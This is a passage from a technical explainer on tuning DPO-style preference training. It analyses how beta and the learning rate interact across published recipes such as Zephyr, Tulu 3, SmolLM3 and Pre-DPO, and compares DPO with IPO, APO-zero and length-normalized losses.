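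If both answers have n tokens, this becomes −log σ((β/n)Δ), which is the ordinary DPO loss with a beta of β/n. For 300-token answers, a length-normalized beta of 5 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary beta of about 0.017, and Zephyr's ordinary beta of 0.1 is equivalent to a length-normalized beta of 30. The table gives the ordinary equivalents of the four length-normalized betas that *Tulu 3* tested.

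| Answer length in tokens | Beta 2 | Beta 5 | Beta 10 | Beta 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

For 300-token answers, Tulu 3's effective beta is about a sixth of Zephyr's, so the model can move further before a pair saturates. For the value inside the sigmoid to reach 3, the model's preference for the better answer has to grow by 0.6 in log-probability per token with Tulu 3's beta, but only 0.1 with Zephyr's.

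The conversion is only approximate for a real dataset, because answers vary in length. Suppose half the pairs have 100-token answers and half have 500-token answers. A length-normalized beta of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.05 for the short pairs and 0.01 for the long ones. Their average is 0.03, but dividing 5 by the average length gives 0.017. No single ordinary beta matches both groups, even under Adam.

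The two losses also differ when one answer in a pair is longer than the other. Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The totals rise by 4 and 2, so the margin in ordinary DPO is 2, even though neither answer gained more per token. With length normalization, the margin is zero. *Tulu 3* cites this kind of length bias, which is common in human and model judgments, as the reason for normalizing.

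### What Tulu 3 searched

Tulu 3 compared methods and settings on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint. It took candidate values from earlier work, including the Tulu 2 paper, and scored each model by its average over a broad set of benchmarks. The next table lists its DPO runs, all at batch size 32, with the length-normalized betas converted assuming 300-token answers.

| Method | Learning rate | Beta | Beta at 300 tokens | Epochs | Average score |
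|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | | | | | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 5e-7 | 2 | 0.0067 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5e-7 | 5 | 0.017 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized | 5e-7 | 10 | 0.033 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 5e-7 | 15 | 0.05 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized | 1e-7 | 5 | 0.017 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized | 5e-7 | 5 | 0.017 | 1 | 57.3 |

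Every other length-normalized run in this search differs in one setting from the run with a learning rate of 5e-7, a beta of 5 and three epochs. That run scored 53.4, below the SFT checkpoint. Raising beta, lowering the learning rate and training for fewer epochs each improved the score. All three changes should keep the model closer to the reference, so the original settings probably moved it too far, but the table has no KL figures to confirm this.

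In the three-epoch runs, scores rose with beta up to 15, the highest value tested. The final recipe nevertheless uses a beta of 5 and one epoch, because that run had the best score, 57.3. The developers report no one-epoch runs at beta 10 or 15. A larger beta may have helped only by limiting the damage from training too long, in which case its advantage would shrink in a one-epoch run. Alternatively, a one-epoch run at beta 10 might have scored higher than 57.3.

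The search is also weak evidence for length normalization. *Tulu 3* concludes that length-normalized DPO was the only method to beat the SFT checkpoint overall, but it tried six runs of that method and only one of ordinary DPO, with the settings from Zephyr and Tulu 2. That one run scored 55.2, near the top of the 46.8 to 55.7 range for length-normalized runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs.

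If we order these five runs by converted beta, the score rises from 46.8 at 0.0067 to 55.7 at 0.05, and ordinary DPO at 0.1 scores about the same as the best of them. The size of beta could explain most of this pattern without any benefit from length normalization. The clearest improvement came from stopping after one epoch, which the developers don't report trying with ordinary DPO. Length normalization may still be better, but a fair test would need a one-epoch run of each method at comparable betas.

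SimPO also had little tuning, with just two runs, which scored 51.8 and 52.9. Like length-normalized DPO, it divides an answer's log-probability by its length, but it has no reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin. Both runs used one epoch at batch size 128, so they had a quarter as many steps as the best length-normalized DPO run.

Three epochs were better than one for Zephyr but worse for Tulu 3. One would expect this if beta and the learning-rate budget interact. At Zephyr's beta of 0.1, pairs saturate early, so extra epochs change the model less. At Tulu 3's equivalent of 0.017, most pairs may still change the model in the second and third epochs. However, the base models and scores also differed. The Zephyr comparison used chat scores, while the Tulu 3 average includes mathematics, factual knowledge and safety, where scores may fall more when a model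 moves far from its starting point.

### From the search to the final Tulu 3 models

The final 8B model was trained with the winning learning rate, beta and number of epochs, but with a batch size of 128 instead of 32 and 271,409 preference pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback. Because the batch size and the dataset grew by similar factors, the number of steps barely changed, from about 2,000 in the search to 2,120 in the final run, and the learning-rate budget rose only from about 5e-4 to 5.3e-4. *Tulu 3* doesn't mention this, but it may be why a setting from a small experiment still worked on much more data.

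At 70B, the developers swept only the learning rate. On one mixture of preference data, 5e-7 scored 72.7, and three lower rates, from 1e-7 to 2e-7, scored between 71.0 and 71.2. On the final mixture, 2e-7 scored 74.4 and 5e-7 only 71.1. They chose 2e-7 and kept beta at 5. They explain the lower rate partly by common practice in SFT, where larger models usually get lower learning rates.

The ranking may have reversed because the final mixture had more data. It had 334,302 pairs, while the first had roughly 100,000, judging from the datasets it contained. At batch size 128, the better learning rate on each mixture gives a similar budget, about 2e-4 on the first and 2.6e-4 on the final one. Using 5e-7 on the final mixture would give 6.5e-4. The 8B winners in the grids on Dolci and UltraFeedback had similar budgets too. But each 70B score appears to come from one run, so a difference of one or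 two points may be noise.

A joint grid over beta and learning rate would have been feasible at 8B, where a DPO run took 80 H100 GPU-hours. At 70B, one run took 1,216 GPU-hours, so nine runs would have taken about 10,900, almost as many as Mahadik and colleagues used for all their grids.

### Olmo 3 and a 2026 successor

*Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps DPO as the middle stage of post-training, between SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, its preferred answers come from Qwen3 32B and its rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. For Zephyr, by contrast, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback, taking the highest rated of four answers as the preferred one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three.

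Answers from such unequal models may be easier to tell apart. If so, margins would grow faster and pairs would saturate sooner at a given beta. This is a guess, but it is one reason not to reuse a setting from UltraFeedback. The best settings for the two datasets did differ in the joint grids on Olmo 3's data.

Olmo 3 also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT checkpoint, so the DPO setting with the highest immediate score may not be the best starting point for that last stage. Tulu 3 also ends with reinforcement learning, but it compared DPO settings by their scores before that stage.

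Answer length matters more for reasoning models such as Olmo 3 Think, which write out long chains of thought. On a 5,000-token answer, Tulu 3's beta of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.001. Reusing Tulu 3's setting for a reasoning model therefore means training with a much smaller ordinary beta than Tulu 3 had.

Zephyr's learning rate was still in use in 2026. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew language models, lists a peak learning rate of 5e-7 for DPO, with a cosine decay to 5e-8, 50 steps of warmup and a batch size of 144. The instruction-following models trained for one epoch. The reasoning models had only 30 steps of DPO, after reinforcement learning. If the same warmup applied to them, their learning rate never got above 3e-7. The paper's table of DPO settings has no entry for beta, so the learning rate is hard to compare with those in other recipes.

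### The recipes side by side

The table below covers the recipes with a known or probable beta. Step counts are estimates from the dataset and batch sizes. Neither Tulu paper lists the optimizer among its DPO settings.

| Recipe | Model size | Optimizer | Learning rate | Beta | Steps | What the developers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | AdamW | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 6,000 | Epochs of SFT and DPO |
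| Tulu 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Not listed | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 6,000 | Nothing reported; values from Zephyr |
| Handbook, Zephyr | 7B | AdamW | 5e-7 | 0.01 (probable) | 500 | Not reported |
| Handbook, Gemma | 7B | AdamW | 5e-7 | 0.05 (probable) | Two epochs | Not reported |
| Tulu 3 | 8B | Not listed | 5e-7 | 5 (0.017 at 300 tokens) | 2,120 | Beta, learning rate and epochs, one at a time |
| Tulu 3 | 70B | Not listed | 2e-7 | 5 (0.017 at 300 tokens) | 2,610 | Learning rate |

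Five of the six rows have the same learning rate, but they are not independent results. Tulu 2 took the value from Zephyr, and Tulu 3's search started from values in earlier papers. Only Tulu 3 reports testing other learning rates. At 8B, the one lower rate it tested did better than 5e-7 over three epochs, and at 70B the lower rate did better on the final data.

The same learning rate also had very different effects across runs because they differed in length and beta. Under Adam, the value inside the sigmoid initially grows in proportion to beta times the learning-rate budget. The next table shows this product, using the converted beta for Tulu 3.

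| Recipe | Learning-rate budget | Beta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tulu 2 | 1.5e-3 | 0.1 | 1.5e-4 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 5.3e-4 | 0.017 | 8.8e-6 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 2.6e-4 | 0.017 | 4.4e-6 |
| Handbook, Zephyr | 1.25e-4 | 0.01 | 1.25e-6 |

By this estimate, Zephyr's original run went about 17 times as far toward saturation as the final Tulu 3 run at 8B, and 120 times as far as the handbook's version of Zephyr. These ratios are uncertain because models differ in how much a given step changes the margin, and the Tulu 3 estimate depends on the assumed 300 tokens. Larger batches also give less noisy gradients, so each Adam step at batch size 128 may achieve up to about twice as much as one at 32. Still, the gaps are large enough that the pairs in Zephyr's original run probably saturated much more than those in the other runs.

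The recipes don't show how the learning rate should change with beta. A plot of one against the other would be almost flat, but this doesn't establish that they are independent, because no recipe in the table reports a learning-rate sweep at more than one beta, and the data, model and number of steps often change from row to row. Even the two versions of Zephyr differ in batch size, schedule and number of epochs as well as beta.

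In the published results, some of these settings trained stably and improved on an SFT checkpoint, so they are reasonable starting points, though they don't always transfer. A learning rate of 5e-7 with a beta of 0.1 and three epochs on UltraFeedback improved the chat scores of both Zephyr and the 70B Tulu 2 model, but the same settings lowered the average score of the early Tulu 3 checkpoint by half a point.

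## Method comparisons and sweeps over beta alone

Developers sweep beta both to tune DPO and to compare it with other preference methods, because most of those methods also have a coefficient called beta. Hugging Face published an early comparison of this kind in January 2024, covering DPO, IPO (which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one) and KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs).

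*Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a page in Hugging Face's code repository, describes runs of each method in several configurations. Hugging Face trained the SFT checkpoint behind Zephyr on UltraFeedback, and the chat model OpenHermes-2.5 on data from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hugging Face's *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO* gives the second model's full name as OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Both models build on Mistral 7B, so the comparison covers two datasets but only one base model.

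These models are now out of date, but the design is still in use. Sweeping beta for each method is fairer than using the same value for all of them, because beta means something different in each loss. The comparison can still favour one method if the learning rate suits it better than the others.

### Why one learning rate is not neutral

For one preference pair, IPO's loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², and its derivative with respect to the margin Δ is 2Δ − 1/β. At the start of training, Δ is zero, so this derivative is −1/β, while DPO's is −β/2. The table compares the sizes of these two starting derivatives.

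| Beta | DPO gradient at the start | IPO gradient at the start | IPO divided by DPO | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Under SGD, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 makes DPO's first step five times as large and IPO's a fifth as large. A sweep over beta at a fixed learning rate therefore speeds up one method while slowing down the other. To keep the first step the same size, a developer would have to divide DPO's learning rate by five and multiply IPO's by five.

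After the first step, IPO is simpler than DPO. If the sensitivity g of the margin to the weights is constant, an SGD step on one pair changes βΔ by

ηg²(1 − 2βΔ)

IPO's update to βΔ depends on beta only through βΔ itself, so IPO runs with the same learning rate η follow the same path in βΔ, whatever their beta. DPO runs do so only if they have the same ηβ². Each IPO step multiplies the remaining distance to the target by 1 − 2ηg². Training converges only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires ηg² to be less than 1.

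This limit can rule out learning rates that work well for DPO. Kruzhilov's estimate of g on HelpSteer3 was about 250 at the start, which would limit IPO to learning rates below 1.6e-5. His DPO runs on that dataset used a peak learning rate of 2e-4. At that rate, an IPO step would overshoot the target and end up 24 times as far from it as before. The calculation treats a whole batch as one pair and ignores gradient clipping, so it is only a rough guide.

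Gradient clipping would remove much of the difference between DPO and IPO. At beta 0.1, the first gradient in Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback would have a length of about 9 with DPO and 1,800 with IPO. Clipping at 1 would shorten both to 1, so their first SGD steps would be equal.

Even without clipping, Adam removes the difference in gradient scale, because it cancels both DPO's factor of β/2 and IPO's factor of 1/β. Every pair in the first batch has a margin of zero, so the two methods' gradients also point in the same direction. Adam's first step is therefore the same for DPO and IPO at any beta, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

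The methods still differ in how the gradient on a pair changes as its margin grows. The next table gives this gradient as a multiple of its starting value. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

| βΔ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.46 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −5 |

At beta 0.1, IPO stops raising a pair's margin once it reaches 5, while DPO's gradient at that margin is still about three quarters of its initial size. The same beta therefore keeps an IPO model closer to the reference than a DPO model. IPO also puts much more weight on pairs with negative margins, because its gradient grows without limit as the margin falls, while DPO's can at most double from its initial size.

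Under Adam, a smaller beta lets the model move further with either method, so the opposite effects seen under SGD disappear. The best learning rates for the two methods may still differ, because IPO has a target margin that a slow run may never reach and a fast one may overshoot. By the rough estimate for Qwen3-4B under Adam, at a learning rate of 5e-7, the average margin would reach this target in under 200 steps at beta 0.1 but in about 1,850 at beta 0.01, so a run of 1,000 steps would be too short at the smaller beta.

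### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a more recent search, for the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The model can answer directly or reason at length first, and the developers scored both modes. They first compared several preference losses in one-epoch runs. One of them, APO-zero, raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT checkpoint and did best overall on other benchmarks, so they used it for all later experiments.

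Hugging Face scanned the learning rate and beta only after choosing a loss, which makes this a two-stage search. It doesn't describe tuning each loss separately before that choice, so another loss might have won with better settings.

SmolLM3's developers tested learning rates from 1e-7 to 1e-5, compared with 2e-5 for SFT. Rates about ten times lower than the SFT rate improved both direct answers and extended reasoning, while higher rates made extended reasoning worse. Direct answers scored best at 5e-6, but mostly because of a single coding benchmark, so the developers chose 1e-6.

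Hugging Face recommends scanning learning rates 5 to 20 times lower than the SFT rate and says the best one is highly likely to be in that range. The joint grids of Mahadik and colleagues only partly support this. Their SFT rate was 3e-5, which gives a range of 1.5e-6 to 6e-6. That range includes the best overall rate for Qwen3 at 0.6B and 4B, but not at 1.7B, 8B or 14B. Hugging Face also cites Zephyr as an earlier source for the rule that the DPO rate should be about ten times lower than the SFT rate, but the Zephyr paper reports only one DPO rate. Tulu 2 copied Zephyr's DPO rate, but its SFT rate for the 7B model was 40 times as high.

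The beta scan ran from 0.01 to 0.99, and 0.1 was best in both modes. Smaller values produced models that scored below the SFT checkpoint. The playbook doesn't give the learning rate for these runs, so it isn't clear whether a low beta would also have hurt the model at a lower learning rate.

Hugging Face explains the result by saying that a low beta keeps the model close to the reference, while a high beta lets it fit the preferences more closely. This reverses the usual interpretation of beta. It can be true under SGD at very small betas, but it doesn't fit these scores well, because a model that stays close to the SFT checkpoint should score about the same as that checkpoint, not worse. The model more likely moved too far from the checkpoint, though the playbook gives no KL figures to confirm this.

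An APO-zero beta also isn't directly comparable with a DPO beta. Writing r for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, the loss is

L = 1 − σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l)

APO-zero's gradient starts at half of DPO's. The loss saturates separately for each answer, so the gradient on a pair usually fades at a larger margin than in DPO. If the preferred answer gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses, the gradient at beta 0.1 falls to half its initial strength at a margin of about 35, compared with 11 for DPO. By this measure, a beta of 0.1 in APO-zero corresponds to about 0.03 in DPO, which is within the range of the joint grids on Dolci.

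### A worked example

Even within a single method, the result of a two-stage search can depend on where it starts. The following table uses invented scores (higher is better). The best scores lie along the diagonal, so the best beta increases with the learning rate.

| | Learning rate 5e-7 | Learning rate 1e-6 | Learning rate 2e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.05 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| Beta 0.1 | 58 | 62 | 59 |
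| Beta 0.2 | 52 | 60 | 65 |

In a beta sweep, the best value is 0.05 at the lowest learning rate, 0.1 at the middle one and 0.2 at the highest. Tuning the learning rate afterwards doesn't help, because each of these betas already scores best at the learning rate where it was chosen. The search therefore ends at a score of 60, 62 or 65, depending on the starting learning rate, even if both sweeps are repeated.

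Keeping the two best betas from the first stage makes the search more reliable. A developer who starts at a learning rate of 1e-6 keeps betas of 0.1 and 0.2, tests both at the other learning rates and finds the best setting, which scores 65. If she starts at 5e-7, she keeps 0.05 and 0.1, which improves her result from 60 to 62 but still misses the best setting. The search takes seven runs, compared with five when keeping only the best beta and nine for the full grid.

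These errors can also reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a rival method's best score is 63, at a learning rate of 5e-7. If the developers sweep only beta for both methods at that rate, the rival wins by 63 to 60, but if they also tune the learning rate for both, DPO wins by 65 to 63.

A smooth surface shows how much a two-stage search can lose. Let x and y be the distances of the log learning rate and log beta from their best values, in units that make the score fall by

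x² + y² − 2ρxy

Here ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how strongly the two settings interact. If the learning rate starts at distance x₀ from its optimum, the beta sweep finds its best score at y = ρx₀, and the learning-rate sweep then finds its best score at x = ρ²x₀. That score is still ρ²(1 − ρ²)x₀² below the maximum. If the settings don't interact, ρ is zero and the search finds the optimum.

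The loss is largest when ρ² is 0.5, where it equals a quarter of x₀². It shrinks again when the interaction is very strong. With ρ at 0.95, the learning rate remains 90% as far from its best value on the log scale as it was at the start, but the loss is only about 9% of x₀². Many combinations of beta and learning rate then score almost equally well because they lie along a long, nearly flat ridge. A two-stage search can therefore produce a good model but misidentify the best beta.

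### How thorough published searches are

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tuned DPO in two stages. It first tested seven betas from 0.005 to 1 at a learning rate of 6e-7, then tried the two best betas at 3e-7, 5e-7, 8e-7 and 1e-6. This took 15 runs per starting model, where a full grid would have taken 35. It based its search ranges on those in the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO, a method it also tuned as a baseline.

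Their own method, Pre-DPO, trains a model twice. The first round uses DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the original model and uses DPO with the first-round model as its reference, which they call a guiding reference model. The next table gives the best beta and learning rate for DPO and for Pre-DPO with a DPO-trained guide, and the best learning rate for SimPO.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO | SimPO learning rate |
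|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, base | 0.005, 1e-6 | 0.05, 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, instruct | 0.05, 6e-7 | 0.05, 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.005, 8e-7 | 0.2, 8e-7 | 8e-7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.01, 5e-7 | 0.05, 1e-6 | 1e-6 |

SimPO's best learning rate was the same as DPO's for the two base models, but higher for both instruct models. On the Qwen2.5 instruct model, tuned DPO had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 52.2%, and tuned SimPO had 51.7%. This gap is so small that using the same learning rate for both could easily have changed which method scored higher.

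Pre-DPO usually needed a larger beta than DPO, up to 40 times as large for the Qwen2.5 base model. This makes sense because its margins don't start at zero. If the guide has raised a pair's margin by 30, the second round starts that pair at −30. At beta 0.1, the pair's sigmoid factor is then 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the guide made no progress. At beta 0.005, the factors are 0.54 and 0.5. A very small beta therefore gives the two pairs almost equal weight, even though the guide is meant to weight them differently.

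Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points on average, but the DPO baseline may have had room to improve. For the Llama 3.2 base model, the best DPO run used the lowest beta and the highest learning rate in the search. Both settings let the model move further from the reference model, so an even lower beta or higher learning rate might have done better. The search also covered a 200-fold range of beta but only a 3.3-fold range of learning rates, which was too narrow if the best learning rate changed much with beta.

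Pan and colleagues also trained DPO for two epochs, to check that Pre-DPO's gain didn't come only from extra training. The second epoch raised DPO's win rate from 10.5% to 11.0% on the Llama 3.2 base model and lowered it from 36.3% to 35.2% on the instruct model. Pre-DPO reached 12.5% and 39.3% on the same models. A second epoch doubles the learning-rate budget, and they list no separate best settings for these runs. If they kept the one-epoch settings, the comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, especially on the instruct model, where a lower learning rate or a larger beta might have avoided the drop.

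Some published sweeps find differences too small to rank the settings. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. At a learning rate of 5e-6, betas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave accuracies between 89.69% and 89.75%. This range is about 24 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, well within what chance could produce. In a later experiment, a run with beta 0.2 and the same learning rate reached 90.05%, so two runs with apparently the same settings differed five times as much as the three betas did, although the length of training may also have differed.

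The study's loss also has no reference model. It is −log σ(β[log P(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x)]), where y_w is the correct label and y_l the incorrect one. With only two possible labels, this equals the ordinary SFT loss, −log P(y_w | x), when beta is 1. Sweeping beta is therefore closer to changing a classifier's temperature than to changing how strongly DPO keeps a model close to its reference. The match with the SFT loss also helps explain why training with this loss alone reached 89.46%, close to the 89.87% from SFT alone.

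The differences in the legal reward-model sweep are larger. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* scored Ministral-8B by how often it gave the better of two answers a higher log-probability. This score doesn't contain beta, so it avoids the problem of comparing losses across betas. The table gives the accuracy for each beta at the default learning rate and for each learning rate at the default beta.

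| Beta, at learning rate 2e-5 | Accuracy | Learning rate, at beta 0.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.1% | 5e-6 | 70.5% |
| 0.05 | 71.8% | 2e-5 | 73.7% |
| 0.1 | 73.7% | 5e-5 | 72.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 1e-4 | 69.4% |

The defaults scored best in both sweeps and in separate sweeps over the size of the LoRA weights and the number of epochs. Every setting on the diagonal of the invented table would also score best in a pair of sweeps like this. No single change tested improved on the defaults, but a joint change, such as a larger beta with a higher learning rate, might have.

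The researchers ran each setting with only one seed and tested it on 373 pairs. Beta 0.1 beat 0.2 by about three pairs and 0.01 by about 13. On a later version of the training data, three seeds with the default settings scored 71.6%, 71.9% and 72.7%. Random variation of this size could reverse the order of 0.1 and 0.2, but it is less likely to explain the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.01. The researchers also ran the sweeps on the test set itself, so the winning setting's score is probably slightly too high.

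The paper also compares DPO with SFT, with both at a learning rate of 2e-5. Starting from 56.8%, SFT reached 60.3% and DPO reached 72.7%. The sweeps had tuned that rate only for DPO, so this comparison has the same weakness as a shared rate for DPO and IPO. But retuning SFT seems unlikely to close the 12-point gap, because DPO directly trains the difference in log-probability that the test measures, while SFT only makes the preferred answer more likely.

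### When a one-dimensional sweep is enough

A beta sweep at one learning rate is sound when the conclusion is limited to that rate. A team that has fixed its model, data, learning rate and number of steps only needs to know which beta works best under those conditions. Kruzhilov's SGD sweep is also a sound test of what beta does when nothing else changes. Such a sweep is not a sound basis for recommending a beta for other learning rates or for ranking methods.

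A few extra runs can show whether a broader conclusion is reasonable. Four runs, with two betas at each of two learning rates, are enough to estimate the interaction. In the molecule-editing grid of Xiong and colleagues, for example, lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the success rate on the hardest task by 2.0 points at a learning rate of 5e-7 and by 9.8 points at 1e-5. The difference between these effects, 7.8 points, measures the interaction. If the interaction had been near zero, a beta sweep at either learning rate would have shown much the same effect.

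The two learning rates should be far enough apart to cover the range that others are likely to use. Under Adam, beta has little effect at very low rates, so a test with two low rates could miss an interaction at higher ones. The three seeds in the legal study had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. An interaction estimated from four runs is a difference between two differences, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run, or about 1.2 points. An interaction of one or two points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

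After a sweep over beta, a smaller check is to rerun the best beta and the runner-up at a second learning rate. In the invented table, beta 0.05 beats 0.1 by two points at 5e-7, but 0.1 leads by five at 1e-6. The two extra runs are enough to show that the first ranking doesn't carry over, although they don't locate the best setting.

A report of a beta sweep should state the learning rate, how the developers chose it and which beta they used when choosing it. Readers also need the schedule, batch size and number of steps to work out the learning-rate budget, and the optimizer and clipping threshold to judge whether beta changed the size of the steps. The report should also specify the exact loss, because APO-zero, length-normalized DPO and a loss without a reference model use beta differently.

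The scores for every beta are more useful than the best beta alone, because they show whether the curve is flat or still rising at the edge of the range. Repeating even one setting with several seeds shows roughly how large a difference must be to stand out from random variation. A paper comparing methods should also report how many runs each method received and whether its learning rate was tuned separately. A method given 15 runs has a better chance of finding a good setting than one given a single run with borrowed defaults.

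## Rescaling the learning rate when beta changes

Suppose a developer who trained with AdamW at a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7 wants to lower beta to 0.01. The constant-product rule raises the learning rate to 5e-6, the constant-ratio rule lowers it to 5e-8, and a third option is to leave it at 5e-7. The highest of these rates is a hundred times the lowest.

### Where the rules come from

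The constant-product rule follows from SGD, whose first step depends on beta and the learning rate only through their product. Kruzhilov uses the rule to pair runs with different betas. He points out that making the learning rate proportional to 1/beta largely removes the dead zone and the peak he found at a fixed learning rate. He describes this retuning as partial compensation and doesn't claim the matched runs produce the same model.

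Because Adam cancels the beta in front of the gradient, the learning rate can stay the same when beta changes. Much library guidance implies this rule by recommending a learning rate without mentioning beta. For example, *DPO Trainer*, a guide to Hugging Face's TRL library, suggests about 1e-5 for adapters such as LoRA. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* on KTO strongly recommends rates between 5e-7 and 5e-6 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For small datasets, it advises using smaller batches or more epochs rather than going outside that range.

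An October 2025 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* links beta to the learning rate in its advice on KTO, which says that each beta has a maximum learning rate above which performance degrades. This amounts to the constant-ratio rule if the maximum falls in proportion to beta, but the principle alone doesn't establish that it does. The reasoning for a lower maximum at a small beta is that pairs saturate later, so a high learning rate can move the model too far before the loss stops driving updates. KTO's beta controls saturation, as DPO's does, but the two aren't interchangeable.

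The constant-ratio rule makes little sense under SGD, because lowering both beta and the learning rate tenfold would make the first step a hundred times smaller. Hugging Face notes that TRL's DPO trainer uses AdamW by default, so the Adam case applies to most of its users. Its example of switching to SGD uses a learning rate of 1e-6, probably just to show the syntax. Based on Kruzhilov's early estimate of the margin's sensitivity for Qwen3-4B, a run at that rate with beta 0.1 would raise the margin by only about 0.003 per step.

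### From beta 0.1 to beta 0.01 under Adam

The table applies the three rules to a run that reached a margin of 30 at beta 0.1. The calculations treat the margin's sensitivity to the weights and the number of steps as constant. Where the table gives a range, the lower margin applies if Adam fully compensates for the shrinking gradient as pairs saturate, and the higher one applies if it doesn't compensate at all.

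| Rule | Beta | Learning rate | Margin Δ | βΔ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 30 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Constant product | 0.01 | 5e-6 | 300 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Unchanged | 0.01 | 5e-7 | 30 to 86 | 0.3 to 0.86 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Constant ratio | 0.01 | 5e-8 | 3 to 11 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.64 to 0.68 |

The constant-product rule reproduces the original loss, but only by making the margin ten times as large. A real model would probably change too much during training for the assumption of constant sensitivity to hold. If a developer lowered beta to let the model move further, the constant-ratio rule would instead make it move less than before.

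The experiments give little evidence that the constant-product rule preserves quality. In Kruzhilov's main equal-product pair, the run with the smaller beta moved much further from the reference and scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval. Those runs used SGD, the optimizer for which the rule is best justified. Under AdamW, a learning rate of 4e-6 with beta 0.01, close to what the rule gives here, was the best shared setting for the two smallest Qwen3 models in the grids of Mahadik and colleagues but almost the worst for the 4B model. The rule may therefore give a good setting for some models, but the reasoning behind it doesn't explain why.

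Leaving the learning rate unchanged can also fail. In Tulu 3's three-epoch runs at a learning rate of 5e-7, scores fell as beta got smaller, and at a beta of 5 a lower learning rate recovered the drop in scores. This is the most direct evidence for lowering beta and the learning rate together, although it comes from single runs, and training for only one epoch helped even more.

The molecule-editing grid results also support lowering the learning rate, but by less than the constant-ratio rule does. Two settings in the grid gave nearly the same results when one had five times the beta and twice the learning rate of the other. If that relationship held over a tenfold cut in beta, the learning rate would fall by a factor of 2.7, from 5e-7 to about 1.9e-7. This is a long extrapolation from one pair of settings on a specialised task.

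The analysis of Adam explains why no fixed ratio is likely to work everywhere. When beta is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, the learning rate that keeps the margin the same depends on how saturated the original run was. The next table gives that rate for the case where Adam doesn't make up for saturation.

| Original margin | βΔ in the original run | Matching learning rate at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.8e-7 |
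| 30 | 3 | 1.5e-7 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8e-8 |

If Adam compensated for saturation completely, the matching rate would be 5e-7 in every row, so the matching rate for a real run should fall between 5e-7 and the rate listed in the table. A short run that barely saturated at beta 0.1 needs almost no change. A long run that saturated heavily may need a reduction at least as large as the constant-ratio rule gives.

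People often lower beta so that the model can move further, so keeping the same margin may not be the goal. For an AdamW run at beta 0.01, 5e-7 is therefore a sensible first choice. A second run at about 1.5e-7 can help check whether the model moved too far in the first. If the model barely moved in the first run, a higher rate is worth trying.

### A loss without the factor of beta

Kruzhilov proposes changing the loss so that beta no longer scales the gradient. He divides the DPO loss by beta and subtracts a constant:

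L_norm = [−log σ(βΔ) − log 2] / β = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2]

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is −σ(−βΔ). Beta still sets the margin at which a pair saturates, but every run now starts with a derivative of −1/2. Subtracting log 2 makes the loss start at zero. Without the subtraction, the starting loss would be 6.9 at beta 0.1 and 69 at beta 0.01, and it would grow without limit as beta approached zero.

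For any positive beta, the new loss has the same minimizer as the ordinary DPO loss, because dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant don't change which of two models has the lower average loss. Training runs of limited length with the two losses may still produce different models if the optimizer is sensitive to the scale of the loss.

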